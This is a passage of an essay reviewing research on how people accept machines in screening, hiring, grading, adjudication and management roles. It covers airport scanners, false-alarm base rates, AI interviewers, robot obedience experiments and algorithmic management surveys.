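Travellers also seem unwilling to give up much for equal treatment. Security Magazine's *Few Willing to Pay for Equal Treatment in Aviation Screenings* (2017) reports a University of Southern California survey of 222 people recruited online in 2013. About half would pay up to $15 to make screening fairer. Among those asked about random selection, 60% to 80% would not give up any convenience or wait more than five extra minutes. But they already considered random selection fair, so they had little reason to give anything up to improve it. Respondents asked about selection by age, nationality and sex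 were more willing to make sacrifices.

The answers about safety also don't fit the article's title well. Half of the respondents would tolerate up to two in every 100 passengers boarding with contraband, a large concession if they meant it. The study is good evidence that people dislike waiting, but it doesn't show that they care little about discrimination.

Americans are less enthusiastic about face matching. *Public Perceptions of U.S. Government Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (Boudreaux, Yeung and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of a nationally representative panel of 2,841 adults for the research institute RAND. In the survey, 53% supported using face recognition to identify airport travellers and 17% opposed it. Fewer than 25% trusted the government's use of the technology, so many respondents must have supported the airport checks without that trust. RAND's *Public Perceptions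 of Artificial Intelligence for Homeland Security* (2024) dates the survey to 2020, when far fewer checkpoints had cameras.

More recent evidence comes mostly from interested parties. The Algorithmic Justice League's scorecards conflict with a TSA spokesman's remark to The Spokesman-Review in January 2026 that passengers "seem to absolutely appreciate" Touchless ID. The passengers in the Touchless ID lane had all signed up to use it.

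### Why screening suits machines, and where it stops

People accept machines more readily in security screening than elsewhere, perhaps because screening by a person can be intrusive, contact with the machine is brief, and queues are shorter.

The surveys fit the first explanation well. A body scanner spares the passenger a stranger's hands, while a face scan only replaces an officer's glance at a passport. If people mainly want to avoid intrusion, they should like body scanners more than face matching, and they do, by more than 90% to 53%. (The surveys differ in country, date and wording, so the size of the gap means little.)

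The short time a checkpoint camera takes explains less of its acceptance than travellers' expectation that somebody will check who they are before a flight. A camera in a park takes even less time, but people there don't expect to be identified. In RAND's survey, only 33% supported using face recognition to identify people in public spaces, and 38% opposed it.

In a RAND survey, 89% of respondents considered privacy important in government face recognition, compared with 75% for speed and 66% for convenience, but they could rate all three as important. In practice, more than two million people had joined TSA's PreCheck programme by 2017, according to Security Magazine, paying a fee and undergoing a background check for a wait at least five minutes shorter. The time saved may shrink as a scheme spreads. Touchless ID, for example, is quick partly because passengers must sign up in advance,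 which keeps the lane short.

Between 2016 and 2019, the European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a border screening system designed to detect lies, with pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. Volunteers sat at a webcam and answered questions from an animated border guard while software analysed their small facial movements for signs of lying. The developers wanted the system's score to help officers decide whom to examine more closely. An early test on about 30 people put its accuracy at roughly 75%. Critics objected that facial movements are not a reliable sign of lying. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents and obtained only some of them.

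Because the pilots used volunteers, they show little about what ordinary travellers would accept. RAND's survey is a better guide, at least for Americans. Only 29% supported using face recognition to determine whether someone is telling the truth, while 37% opposed it. iBorderCtrl promised quicker crossings and required only a short interview, so it had two of the three features that are supposed to make screening acceptable. But it lacked a simple way to settle an alarm. If X-ray software mistakes a block of cheese for explosives, an officer can open the bag and check, but a traveller wrongly flagged as lying has no comparable way to disprove it. This may matter more than any of the three features, because people forgive a false alarm more easily when it can be cleared up in a minute.

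### Why almost every alarm is false

False alarms vastly outnumber real ones whenever the thing a machine looks for is rare. Suppose that a million passengers pass through a checkpoint and ten of them are real threats. The machine detects 90% of threats and raises a false alarm for 1% of everyone else. These invented numbers give the following results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
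| Real threats | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Other passengers | 10,000 | 989,990 | 999,990 |
| All passengers | 10,009 | 989,991 | 1,000,000 |

Only nine of about 10,009 alarms are real, or one in 1,112. In general, if *p* is the share of passengers who are threats, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber real ones.

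Better detection would barely help, because a machine that caught all ten threats would still raise 10,000 false alarms. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, or checking everyone flagged a second time, would help much more. The lower rate would leave nine real alarms among about 1,009. A second check with the same error rates and independent mistakes would leave about eight real threats and 100 innocent passengers, but the two checks together would catch only 81% of threats because each misses some.

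If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a passenger who goes through 20 checks a year has an 18% chance of at least one. The errors often won't be independent, because a person with a metal implant, or a face that the software reads badly, may set off an alarm on every trip while others never do.

An officer who resolves 20 alarms a shift would encounter a real threat about once every 56 shifts. All the alarms in between would be false, and she may reasonably start to expect the next one to be false too.

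Real machines can perform worse than the invented one. Huegli and colleagues cite detection rates of 75% to 90% and false-alarm rates of 6% to 20% for advanced explosives detection in cabin bags. With one bag per passenger, those rates would produce 60,000 to 200,000 false alarms per million passengers. A lie detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of honest travellers, in line with iBorderCtrl's early test, would produce about 250,000 per million, and officers could not check those alarms by opening a bag.

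### How X-ray screeners respond to alarms

People who hear many false alarms start to ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. A machine that rarely misses creates the opposite danger, because people stop looking when it raises no alarm. Huegli and colleagues tested for both effects in 98 professional screeners from an international airport. Each screener judged 384 X-ray images, some showing guns, knives or bombs hidden inside laptops and other electronic devices. One group worked without explosives-detection software. The other two had software that flagged 75% of the bombs and 9% of the harmless images, and saw the devices either in separate trays or packed inside bags.

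The screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms when the bombs were in trays and 54% when they were in bags. They also missed most of the bombs that the software had not flagged, 60% in trays and 82% in bags. By these figures, the screener and the software together caught about 54% of the bombs in trays and 39% of those in bags, compared with the 75% that the software alone had flagged.

The software did not cause every miss. The bombs were hard to see, and screeners who doubted a correct alarm with a red frame around the bomb would probably not have found many without one. Bombs appeared in about 4% of the experiment's images, far more often than at an airport, so the cry-wolf effect could be stronger in real work. Airports try to counter it by projecting fictional threats onto images of real bags, which raises the share of images with a target to between 2% and 4%. The screeners' stated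 trust in the software had no significant correlation with how often they followed it.

In a newer experiment, reported in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students look for knives, guns, scissors and cutters in simulated subway baggage, using software that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Zhou measured sensitivity (*d′*), the ability to tell dangerous bags from safe ones. It equals *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so a person can't raise it just by calling every bag dangerous.

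When the software gave a plain "Danger" or "Safe" message, the students and software together outperformed the software alone by about 70% at the lowest reliability, 41% at the middle one and 11% at the highest. Zhou also tested a graded version with two extra messages for uncertain cases. With this version at 90% reliability, the students and software together did worse than the software alone, with an average *d′* of 1.87 compared with 2.56.

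These results are tentative because each reliability group had only six people, none of them a professional screener. Zhou also excluded a participant who had done worse than the software, which tends to inflate the human contribution. A human check helps most when the person can see something the machine has missed. The students may have added more than Huegli and colleagues' screeners because a pair of scissors in a bag is easier to recognise than a bomb built into a laptop.

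Explaining the software to screeners may not be enough to improve their judgement. Staufer, Schwaninger and Sterchi (2025), in *Knowledge, mental models, and trust regarding AI for baggage screening*, gave 33 screeners either basic or detailed information about software that detects prohibited items. Those given detailed information knew more about the software, but they were no better at explaining its correct and incorrect suggestions and didn't trust it more. The researchers suggest having screeners practise with examples instead.

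Huegli and colleagues recommend searching every bag that the software flags instead of letting screeners decide. This would stop screeners from dismissing correct alarms, but it would also stop them from clearing false ones, which they do well. In the experiment they cleared 87% of false alarms for devices in trays and 92% for devices in bags. With a million harmless bags and a 9% false-alarm rate, screeners would send roughly 7,000 to 12,000 of the falsely flagged bags for a search, while the automatic rule would send all 90,000. The extra security would mean longer queues for passengers, and shorter queues are one of the main reasons they accept the machines.

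## Machines that assess applicants, students and litigants

When an X-ray machine flags a suitcase, an officer can open it to check, but no such check exists for a job interview, an essay or a contract dispute. Assessing these takes judgement, and a person who gets a poor assessment often cannot show that the judgement was wrong. Few applicants resisted the machine in the large interview experiment in the Philippines, even though people may have more reason to resist machines here than at a checkpoint. However, that machine only gathered the evidence, and people did the judging.

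### The AI interviewer

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, 40,103 applications were randomly assigned to the AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human and 13,396 to a group that could choose between the two. A full interview took 10 to 20 minutes and covered up to 14 topics, including the applicant's commute and career goals. Applicants then took a half-hour test of English and reasoning before a recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

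The two assigned groups fared as follows:

| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed a month after starting | 46 | 54 |

In relative terms, the AI group received 12% more offers, started 18% more jobs and had 17% more people in work after a month. In both groups, about 82% of those who started were still there a month later, so the 17% increase came from more people starting, not from a higher share of them staying. Jabarian and Henkel also calculated a 6% advantage in staying among people who had accepted an offer, more than a quarter of whom never started, but Chicago Booth describes it as an advantage among people who had started the job. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the workers hired were no less productive.

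The transcripts suggest why recruiters made more offers. The AI covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human interviewers. Human interviewers also ended about 25% of their interviews early because the applicant failed a requirement, such as living close enough, while the AI did so in about 7%. Ending early saves time for both sides, but the applicant loses the chance to say something that might have impressed the recruiter. In the 2026 version, Jabarian and Henkel attribute the gains to consistency. Differences in how interviewers work add noise to the evidence, and the AI reduced that noise while still adapting its follow-up questions to the applicant.

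Technical faults ended 7% of the AI's interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to go on talking to a machine. In a survey afterwards, applicants rated the AI interviews as significantly less natural than the human ones. They rated the two about equally on stress, comfort and fairness, and were about as likely to recommend the firm to a friend (8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview, 8.84 after a human one). Fewer reported gender discrimination after an AI interview (3.3%, compared with 6% after a human one), though the 6% is based on only about 20 people.

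Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it. Applicants whose call crashed or who hung up in annoyance may well have ignored it, so the ratings probably overstate somewhat how much applicants liked the AI. The figures on offers and job starts avoid this problem because they cover everyone. Jabarian took an unpaid post as the firm's Chief AI Economist in August 2025, after the study ended. He and Henkel had preregistered the study's design, and they state that the firm had no part in the analysis.

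### What the 78% were choosing

Convenience may explain much of the preference for the AI. It could interview an applicant at any hour, including straight after the invitation arrived, while a human recruiter had to find a slot. Among people who applied online and eventually started work, the average wait for an interview was about half a day with the AI and nearly two days with a human. Applicants in this market often apply to several recruitment firms at once, so a quick interview is worth having. (The time saved didn't last. Recruiters took longer to decide after AI interviews, and the whole process from application to first day had a median of 22 days, compared with 19 after human interviews. Applicants could hardly have known this when they chose.)

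This explanation can be partly checked, because about a quarter of applicants walked into one of the firm's offices instead of applying online. Easier scheduling should have mattered less to them since they were already there, and 69% of those who made a choice picked the AI. Among online applicants, the figure was 82%. The two groups may differ in other ways, and a walk-in applicant might still have had to wait for a recruiter. Even so, 69% is probably closer to the share who would choose the AI if both interviewers were equally available. That is still a clear majority, even though these applicants gave their answer to a human recruiter in person.

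The way the firm offered the choice may also have led more applicants to pick the AI. If an applicant didn't respond to the invitation in time, the AI phoned her, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer she wanted. The firm did this because few applicants had ever spoken to a voice agent, but an applicant already on the phone with the AI has a reason to continue with it.

Most surveyed applicants had chosen the AI interviewer, whether they expected AI to affect them well at work (77%) or badly (65%). Some of those who expected bad effects may have chosen it to get an earlier appointment.

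Recruiters also still made every hiring decision, so the 78% were giving up only a human interviewer. Jabarian cautions that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

### Interviews with nobody on the other end

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied almost the reverse arrangement, in which a machine may judge the answers but neither a person nor a machine talks with the applicant. From April 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. A control group of 667 applicants had no interview. The researchers invited another 94 to a live online interview and the remaining 2,535 to an asynchronous interview, in which applicants record answers to set questions on a website, by audio or video, with no interviewer present.

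About 85 in 100 applicants continued when there was no interview, compared with 68 when there was a live interview and 40 when there was an asynchronous one. These estimates are based on falls from the control group of 17 percentage points (20%) for the live interview and 45 points (53%) for the asynchronous one. The live group had only 94 people, so its figure could be off by about ten points either way, but that is much less than the 28-point gap between the two formats. The asynchronous format also put off some of the best-qualified applicants.

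The 53% measures the effect of the asynchronous format, not of AI assessment, because the researchers assigned an AI assessor to about half of the asynchronous interviews and human assessors to the other half. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people interested in such jobs, participants believed that employers invite more candidates to asynchronous interviews, which lowers each candidate's chances, and they considered the process less fair. The first belief is reasonable, since a recorded interview takes very little staff time and employers therefore have little reason to be selective about whom they invite.

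The Filipino call-centre applicants also spoke to software, but far fewer of them withdrew than the American web designers. Anna AI asked them follow-up questions and let them ask their own, whereas the web designers recorded themselves for a website and got no response. People may therefore mind getting no response more than they mind talking to a machine. This is only a guess, because the two groups also differ in how many other jobs they can apply for, and that alone could produce a large gap in how many withdraw.

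Avery and colleagues studied the assessor separately by having professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 interviews. The AI gave higher scores than the recruiters did to women and members of under-represented racial minorities, and lower scores to men and to white and Asian applicants. On shortlists based on the AI's scores, the share of women was over 10 percentage points higher and the share of minority candidates over 7 points higher.

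The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants would have a job a year later and how senior it would be. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, and a good or bad first answer affected their scores for later ones. However, these outcomes measure success in getting hired rather than performance in the job. Most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, so some of the employers who later hired these applicants may have relied on similar scores.

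Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete an asynchronous interview, but more likely to do well with the AI if they did. An employer who adopts both asynchronous interviews and AI assessment therefore loses some applicants whom the AI would have rated higher than a human recruiter would. The employer may then conclude that women dislike being assessed by AI, when it was the recording that deterred them.

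### Giving the interviewer a face

Anna AI was a voice on the telephone, but some firms now sell AI interviewers with lifelike faces, which have an apparent race and sex. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these affect how applicants see the process. Its 215 participants, recruited online, took part in a simulated job interview with a photorealistic figure that appeared black or white and male or female. The figure matched the participant's race and gender, only one of them, or neither. A language model produced the figure's side of the conversation. Every participant then received the same scripted rejection.

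Participants whose interviewer appeared to be of another race perceived more ethnic bias, although the software and the outcome were the same for everyone. They also looked at the interviewer's face more. Trust after the interview was high in every group, so an employer who measured only trust would have missed the difference in perceived bias.

The results on fairness are harder to explain. Participants who shared just one trait with the interviewer considered the process less fair than those who shared both or neither. If people simply favoured interviewers like themselves, a partial match should have fallen in between. The groups averaged only about 54 people and no real job was at stake, so this result needs repeating before anyone uses it to design an interviewer. Lau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Biswas and colleagues with pre-recorded interviewers, in which the interviewer's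 race and gender had no effect of their own on perceived fairness.

The finding on perceived bias matters because impartiality is one of the main reasons people give for preferring machines. A machine seems impartial because it belongs to no group, and giving it a face makes it seem less so. An employer could avoid this by using plain text or a voice, though a voice usually suggests a sex too.

### A human after the rejection

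Applicants are more comfortable with machines that interview them than with machines that have the power to reject them, often before anyone has read the application. An employer can offer to have a person review the rejection. In Wang and colleagues' survey of American job seekers, this offer made respondents 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose a hiring system.

Respondents may value review because it catches mistakes or because it shows the applicant that somebody took her seriously. Wang and colleagues tried to separate these reasons by varying the share of qualified applicants a system wrongly rejected. If respondents valued review only for catching mistakes, it should have been worth more to them when that share was 30% than when it was 10%. Its value hardly changed, and the difference was well within the 5 points in either direction that the researchers had decided in advance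 to treat as negligible.

Respect is a plausible explanation for this, but there are others. Respondents knew that re-review was available but not how often it succeeded. They may have suspected that an employer with a 30% error rate would also handle appeals badly, which would cancel out the greater need for them. Respondents were also comparing systems on a screen, and people who have just lost a job they wanted might care much more about whether the appeal works.

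It is also unclear whether the reviewer has to be a person. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Lyons and colleagues (2022) in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of the review than about who carried it out. A human appeal that ends after the job has been filled is of little practical use to the applicant, even if it shows respect.

### Grades and feedback

Unlike job applicants, students usually know the person who would otherwise assess them. They may prefer a teacher who might remember that they have been ill, or distrust one who they think has favourites. In *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (2024), Chai and colleagues gave college students short scenarios in which either a teacher or an algorithm evaluated them. The 172 students in the first of three experiments considered the algorithm fairer. The later experiments linked this to transparency. Students expected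 an algorithm to apply criteria they could know about, and the difference in perceived fairness shrank when the student in the scenario received an explanation of the result. Teachers may therefore be able to remove most of the difference by explaining their marks.

These grades were imagined, and students who have actually failed may feel differently. Feedback is easier to study with real text. For *Evaluating Trust in AI, Human, and Co-produced Feedback Among Undergraduate Students* (2025), Zhang and colleagues had 91 undergraduates rate feedback from an AI, from a human and from the two together. Before they knew the source, students generally rated the AI and joint feedback as more useful and objective than the human's. After learning the source, they rated only the AI's feedback as less genuine than before. The joint feedback kept its good ratings.

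The feedback itself had not changed, so the drop came from knowing that it did not come from a person. A teacher who carefully reads, edits and signs an AI's comments might keep most of their quality and avoid that drop. Feedback is a mild test of acceptance because students can ignore it, but they cannot ignore grades that control entry to university. In England in 2020, a statistical model helped to set exam results, and the government abandoned those results within days.

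### Judges and arbitrators

A court gives people the right to put their case before it decides, which an employer or an examiner usually doesn't. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia examined how much this matters in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), using two experiments in which ordinary people judged the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. The researchers also varied whether the parties had a hearing and whether they could understand the reasoning behind the decision.

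The gap in perceived fairness between the human and the AI judge narrowed when there was a hearing, and also when people could understand the decision. With both, a machine court could seem no less fair than some human ones. This matters because many human decisions come without a hearing or much explanation. Someone with a small claim may be choosing between a machine court that offers a hearing and an official who decides from a file.

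The gap had more to do with participants' doubts that the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly than with whether the parties could have their say. A hearing may help partly because people see it as a way to get the facts right. If so, the gap could shrink as people come to believe that AI judges are accurate, although the experiments date from 2022 and don't show whether it has.

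Arbitration has gone further than the courts, because the parties can agree on who will decide. Late in 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a large non-profit provider of private dispute resolution, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties have agreed to settle on documents alone. The software, which its developers trained on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards, analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft and issues the final decision, so the software's role is to recommend, in terms of the four degrees of involvement.

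The service thus lacks the hearing that made AI judges more acceptable to Chen and colleagues' participants. But parties to a documents-only arbitration have already given up an oral hearing, usually to save time and money, even when the arbitrator is human. They are also mostly businesses that chose the procedure. Their consent is good evidence that an AI can be acceptable to two building firms in a dispute over an invoice, but little evidence of whether it would be acceptable to a tenant facing eviction, who has not agreed to anything.

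### Who decides, who listens and who loses

In all these settings, acceptance depends heavily on who makes the final decision. Wang and colleagues give the most precise estimate for hiring. Compared with an AI that decided alone, job seekers were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a system in which the AI made suggestions and a human decided, and 25.7 points more likely to choose one in which the AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who remained. The second arrangement is much worse for anyone the AI wrongly screens out, because no human sees their application. Yet respondents were only 3 points less likely to choose it than the first, and this gap did not grow when the AI made more errors. They seem to have responded to the presence of a human without considering which applications the human would see. An employer could therefore satisfy most of this preference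 without having a human review any application the AI rejects.

Being heard comes second, in several forms. In the same survey, the option of asking for a human evaluation from the outset added 12.9 points and a meaningful explanation added 12.8, while an independent audit for bias added 6.8. An audit may well do more than an explanation to prevent discrimination, but an applicant can't use it to argue her own case.

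The outcome matters too. Wang and colleagues cite a classic review by Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), which found that fair procedure matters most to people who get a bad result. The hardest test of a machine assessor is therefore the opinion of the people it decides against. In the Philippine experiment, more than 90% of applicants got no offer, whichever interviewer they were assigned. This makes the similar fairness ratings more impressive, though the low response to the survey weakens the evidence.

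Employers cannot tell from the number of applications whether applicants consider AI hiring legitimate. On a five-point scale, Wang and colleagues' respondents averaged 3.24 for intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring, but 2.85 for belief that such hiring is legitimate. About one in 13 clearly doubted its legitimacy but clearly intended to apply.

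## Obeying a machine that gives instructions

People who take instructions from a machine have more ways to resist it than travellers and job applicants, who mostly have to put up with what a machine does to them. Because they have to carry out the instructions themselves, they can refuse, argue, work slowly or wait until nobody is watching. Researchers have tested how often people obey robots that give orders in laboratories. Employers already use software to assign and check work, usually without a robot or even a voice.

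### Robots that tell people to keep working

For *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), researchers at the University of Manitoba gave people a very dull job, renaming computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, in batches that grew from 10 files to 5,000. The researchers said they needed the data for a machine-learning system, and told participants three times that they could leave at any time. When someone tried to stop, the experimenter gave up to four increasingly firm prods, from a polite request for more data to a statement that the experiment required them to continue. The experimenter was a human for half the participants, a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and for the other half it was Nao, a robot 58 centimetres tall with a childlike voice.

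*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, reports that 86% of participants kept renaming files to the end when a human gave the instructions, compared with 46% when a robot did. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that it might have been broken, though they had carried on with the task.

A researcher in the next room controlled the seemingly independent robot and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, gave it less varied replies than the actor's. The actor may have done better partly because he was better at arguing. *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (Haring and colleagues, 2021) removed this difference by limiting human and robot coaches to scripted statements. Participants searched blurry radar images for hostile vehicles, and the coach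 urged them to keep practising when they asked to stop. Civilians went on for an average of 21.5 minutes with a human coach and less than 10 with a robot. Military cadets, who are used to a strict chain of command, went on for 27.6 minutes with a human and about 8 to 11 with the robots. A person seems to carry more authority than a robot even when both follow a script.

The machine's shape seems to matter much less. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please Continue, We Need More Data*, also tested a disc-shaped robot and a computer server with lights and sounds. The share of participants who continued to the end was 38% with the disc, 50% with the server and 46% with Nao. The researchers found no effect of the machine's body, or of whether it seemed to act on its own. A server is unlikely to command much respect in its own right, so some of the authority probably came from elsewhere.

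Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file-renaming experiment in Poland with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. This time 63% obeyed the robot and 75% the human, a gap of 12 percentage points instead of 40. But people did much less work for the robot. According to SWPS University, where the study took place, they renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 under a human, and averaged 82 seconds per file instead of 23. (The gap in time is much larger than the gap in files, perhaps because a few people who dawdled pulled up the average.)

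Participants who stayed at the desk but slowed down counted as obedient, although an employer would be unlikely to be satisfied with them. The Alibaba warehouse workers were more efficient under a terminal than under a manager, but the terminal only told them what to collect, whereas Pepper pressed participants to continue a pointless job that many wanted to leave. Software may be good at telling people what to do next and poor at motivating them to do it. However, the warehouse workers were also doing their real jobs, which could explain some of the difference.

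### Electric shocks and a blocked door

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order participants to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) tested a version in which either a professor or a robot gave the orders. For ethical reasons, this version stopped at the tenth button, at 150 volts, while Milgram's went up to 450.

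In both the robot group and the professor group, 18 of 20 people (90%) obeyed and pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, while the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth.

The identical results are weak evidence that the true rates are equal, because with 20 people in each group those rates could differ by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of Milgram's own conditions and found that 43.6% of participants continued to 450 volts. The Polish experiment stopped at 150 volts, so it doesn't show how many people would have gone further on a robot's instructions.

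Another experiment also found no gap. In 2019, Schneeberger and colleagues had either a virtual agent or a person on video chat ask participants to do up to 18 increasingly embarrassing things, such as galloping like a horse. About 45% did all 18 in both cases. So people obeyed humans more than machines in the long, boring tasks, but not when they got a short series of separate requests. Perhaps boredom gives people time to wonder why they are listening to a robot, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

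In most of these experiments, a researcher recruited the participants and introduced the robot. Agrawal and Williams (2017), in *Robot authority and human obedience*, instead put a robot security guard in front of an exit in a building open to the public. The robot told people that the exit was closed and that they should use another one 30 metres away. Nobody introduced the robot or told people that it had any right to give orders, and they had room to walk around it. Of 48 people, 29 (60%) obeyed.

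That robot opened its arms and rose in height when someone kept coming. In a milder version, it only spoke and held a sign, and 29 of 37 people (78%) complied. The difference could be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people obey a more threatening robot more often. Similarly, in a 2021 study by Saunderson and Nejat, a robot persuaded people to change their answers more often when it acted as a peer than when it acted as an authority with control over their rewards.

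The guard's 60% compliance rate may not show that people accepted its authority, because obeying took only a short walk. "This exit is closed" is also as much information as an order, so people who believed it would have gone to the other door whether or not they thought a robot had the right to tell them what to do. A comparison with a printed notice would have been useful.

### Whose authority people obey

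The people in these laboratories may have been obeying the scientists behind the robot. The Manitoba participants had agreed to help with research, and the robot passed on what the researchers seemed to want. Cormier and colleagues, quoted in IEEE Spectrum, acknowledge that people may deflect the authority role from the robot to a person.

Milgram's results give this explanation some support. *Engaged followership and toxic science* argues that people follow an experimenter's harmful instructions partly because they believe in the science. Obedience fell to 48% when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to commercial premises, and to 20% when the experimenter had no academic affiliation. In interviews afterwards, 11 of 46 participants volunteered that they had given the shocks because they were convinced the experiment was important. Haslam and colleagues also found that the experimenter's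 legitimacy affected how many people continued to the end of the experiment.

However, in *Doubting the power of prestige*, Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues (2025) ran a newer Milgram-style experiment inside and outside a university, and presented it as either science or marketing. Neither the location nor the presentation significantly affected obedience. This counts against the idea that people obey out of respect for science in particular, but it does not rule out that they obey whichever organisation recruited them.

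If participants were obeying an organisation, it makes sense that they obeyed a server as much as a humanoid robot, and a robot as much as a professor in the shock experiment. The differences between human and robot in the file and radar tasks are harder to explain, because the same scientists were in charge of both. Participants who thought the robot was broken may have stopped believing that its orders were what the scientists wanted. The robot security guard is even harder to explain, because the people at the exit had met no scientist. But they may have assumed that the building's managers had put it there and that it was passing on their orders.

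To settle whether a robot has authority of its own, an experiment would have to vary who gives the order separately from whether the researchers back it. A person, a robot or a printed notice could tell participants to continue. Some participants would learn that the researchers had approved the order, and others that the researchers knew nothing about it and did not mind if they left. If the second group did not obey the robot, and the first group obeyed a notice as often as a robot, the robot would have no authority of its own. To detect a fall in obedience from 46% to 31% reliably, researchers would need about 165 people in each group, compared with 20 in the Polish shock experiment.

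Whether people obey the machine itself or the organisation behind it matters less in most workplaces, because a human supervisor's authority also comes from the employer. A courier who follows an app is obeying the company that runs it. The experiments suggest that people will often obey an organisation's orders when a machine delivers them, even if they would ignore the same machine on its own.

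### How software manages workers

Software that manages workers assigns tasks, monitors how workers do them and rates the results. Wolt, for example, uses software to match couriers to orders. Monitoring can cover working hours, speed, location, signs of fatigue and even the tone of a phone call. To rate workers, software can set targets and show on a leaderboard who is ahead. The ratings can lead to rewards or penalties and affect pay, future work or dismissal. Lawmakers in the European Union and California have singled out dismissal for human review.

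Because each step affects the next, the software rarely has to pressure anyone as Nao did. A warehouse worker may hurry without being told to if she knows that a slow hour lowers her score and that her score affects next week's shifts. An experiment that counts refusals would not detect this kind of obedience.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers about 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. It published the results in *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). At least one of these tools was in use at 90% of firms in the United States, an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The countries differed most in how many firms let software evaluate people:

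| Firms with tools for | United States | Four European countries | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitoring workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluating workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |

These shares are high partly because the OECD defines algorithmic management broadly, including programs that only record working hours and tools that don't use AI. The survey therefore shows that most of these firms use software for part of a manager's job, but not that most workers are managed by a machine. Tools that penalise poor performance were less common (14%) than tools that reward good performance (23%).

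*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) points out that most research on how being managed by software affects workers concerns gig workers, who take single jobs through an app. Yet warehouses and call centres are among the workplaces that software monitors most closely. The effects are not all bad, since some women in gig work feel safer when an app tracks them.

*When Algorithms Manage Humans* (2025) examined how a platform's personnel practices relate to gig workers' wellbeing and performance, focusing on whether workers felt that they and the company owed each other something beyond work and pay. Good practices were linked to greater wellbeing through this feeling at every level of algorithmic control. The link with performance was weakest at moderate levels of control, which workers could not easily make sense of. It was stronger where the software controlled little, and where it controlled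 a lot by clear rules that allowed for correction.

If this is right, an employer could improve performance more by making the software's rules clear than by slightly relaxing its control. But the researchers could adjust only for differences between workers that they had measured, and they call for studies that follow workers over time or assign conditions at random. The Alibaba experiment did assign conditions at random, but it covered only the handing out of work, probably the step workers mind least.

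### Managing well and being wanted as a boss

People can expect software to manage well without wanting to work under it. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used the tools said their own decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more autonomy. Yet nearly two-thirds of the managers had at least one concern. The most common, reported by 28%, was that it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. The German labour ministry supports the OECD programme behind the survey and is a more neutral sponsor than a company selling such software. But the managers were judging tools that their own firms had adopted.

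Staff may be less enthusiastic. Among firms without these tools, cost was the main reason for not using them in every country. The second was staff resistance in the four European countries and Japan, and a lack of skills in the United States. The evidence of resistance is second-hand, since managers were speaking for their staff. The staff may also have objected to surveillance or feared for their jobs, rather than minded taking instructions from software.

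In a Finnish survey, fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with what their employer told them about algorithmic management, or felt that they could influence decisions about it. The survey appears in a policy study by the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS), a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties. According to the study, employers can prevent the harmful effects if they tell workers how they use the software.

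Neither survey measures how many people would choose an AI as their boss. Someone might expect software to draw up a fairer rota than her supervisor does but still not want to ask it for a day off after a death in the family.

### Luna and the staff of Andon Market

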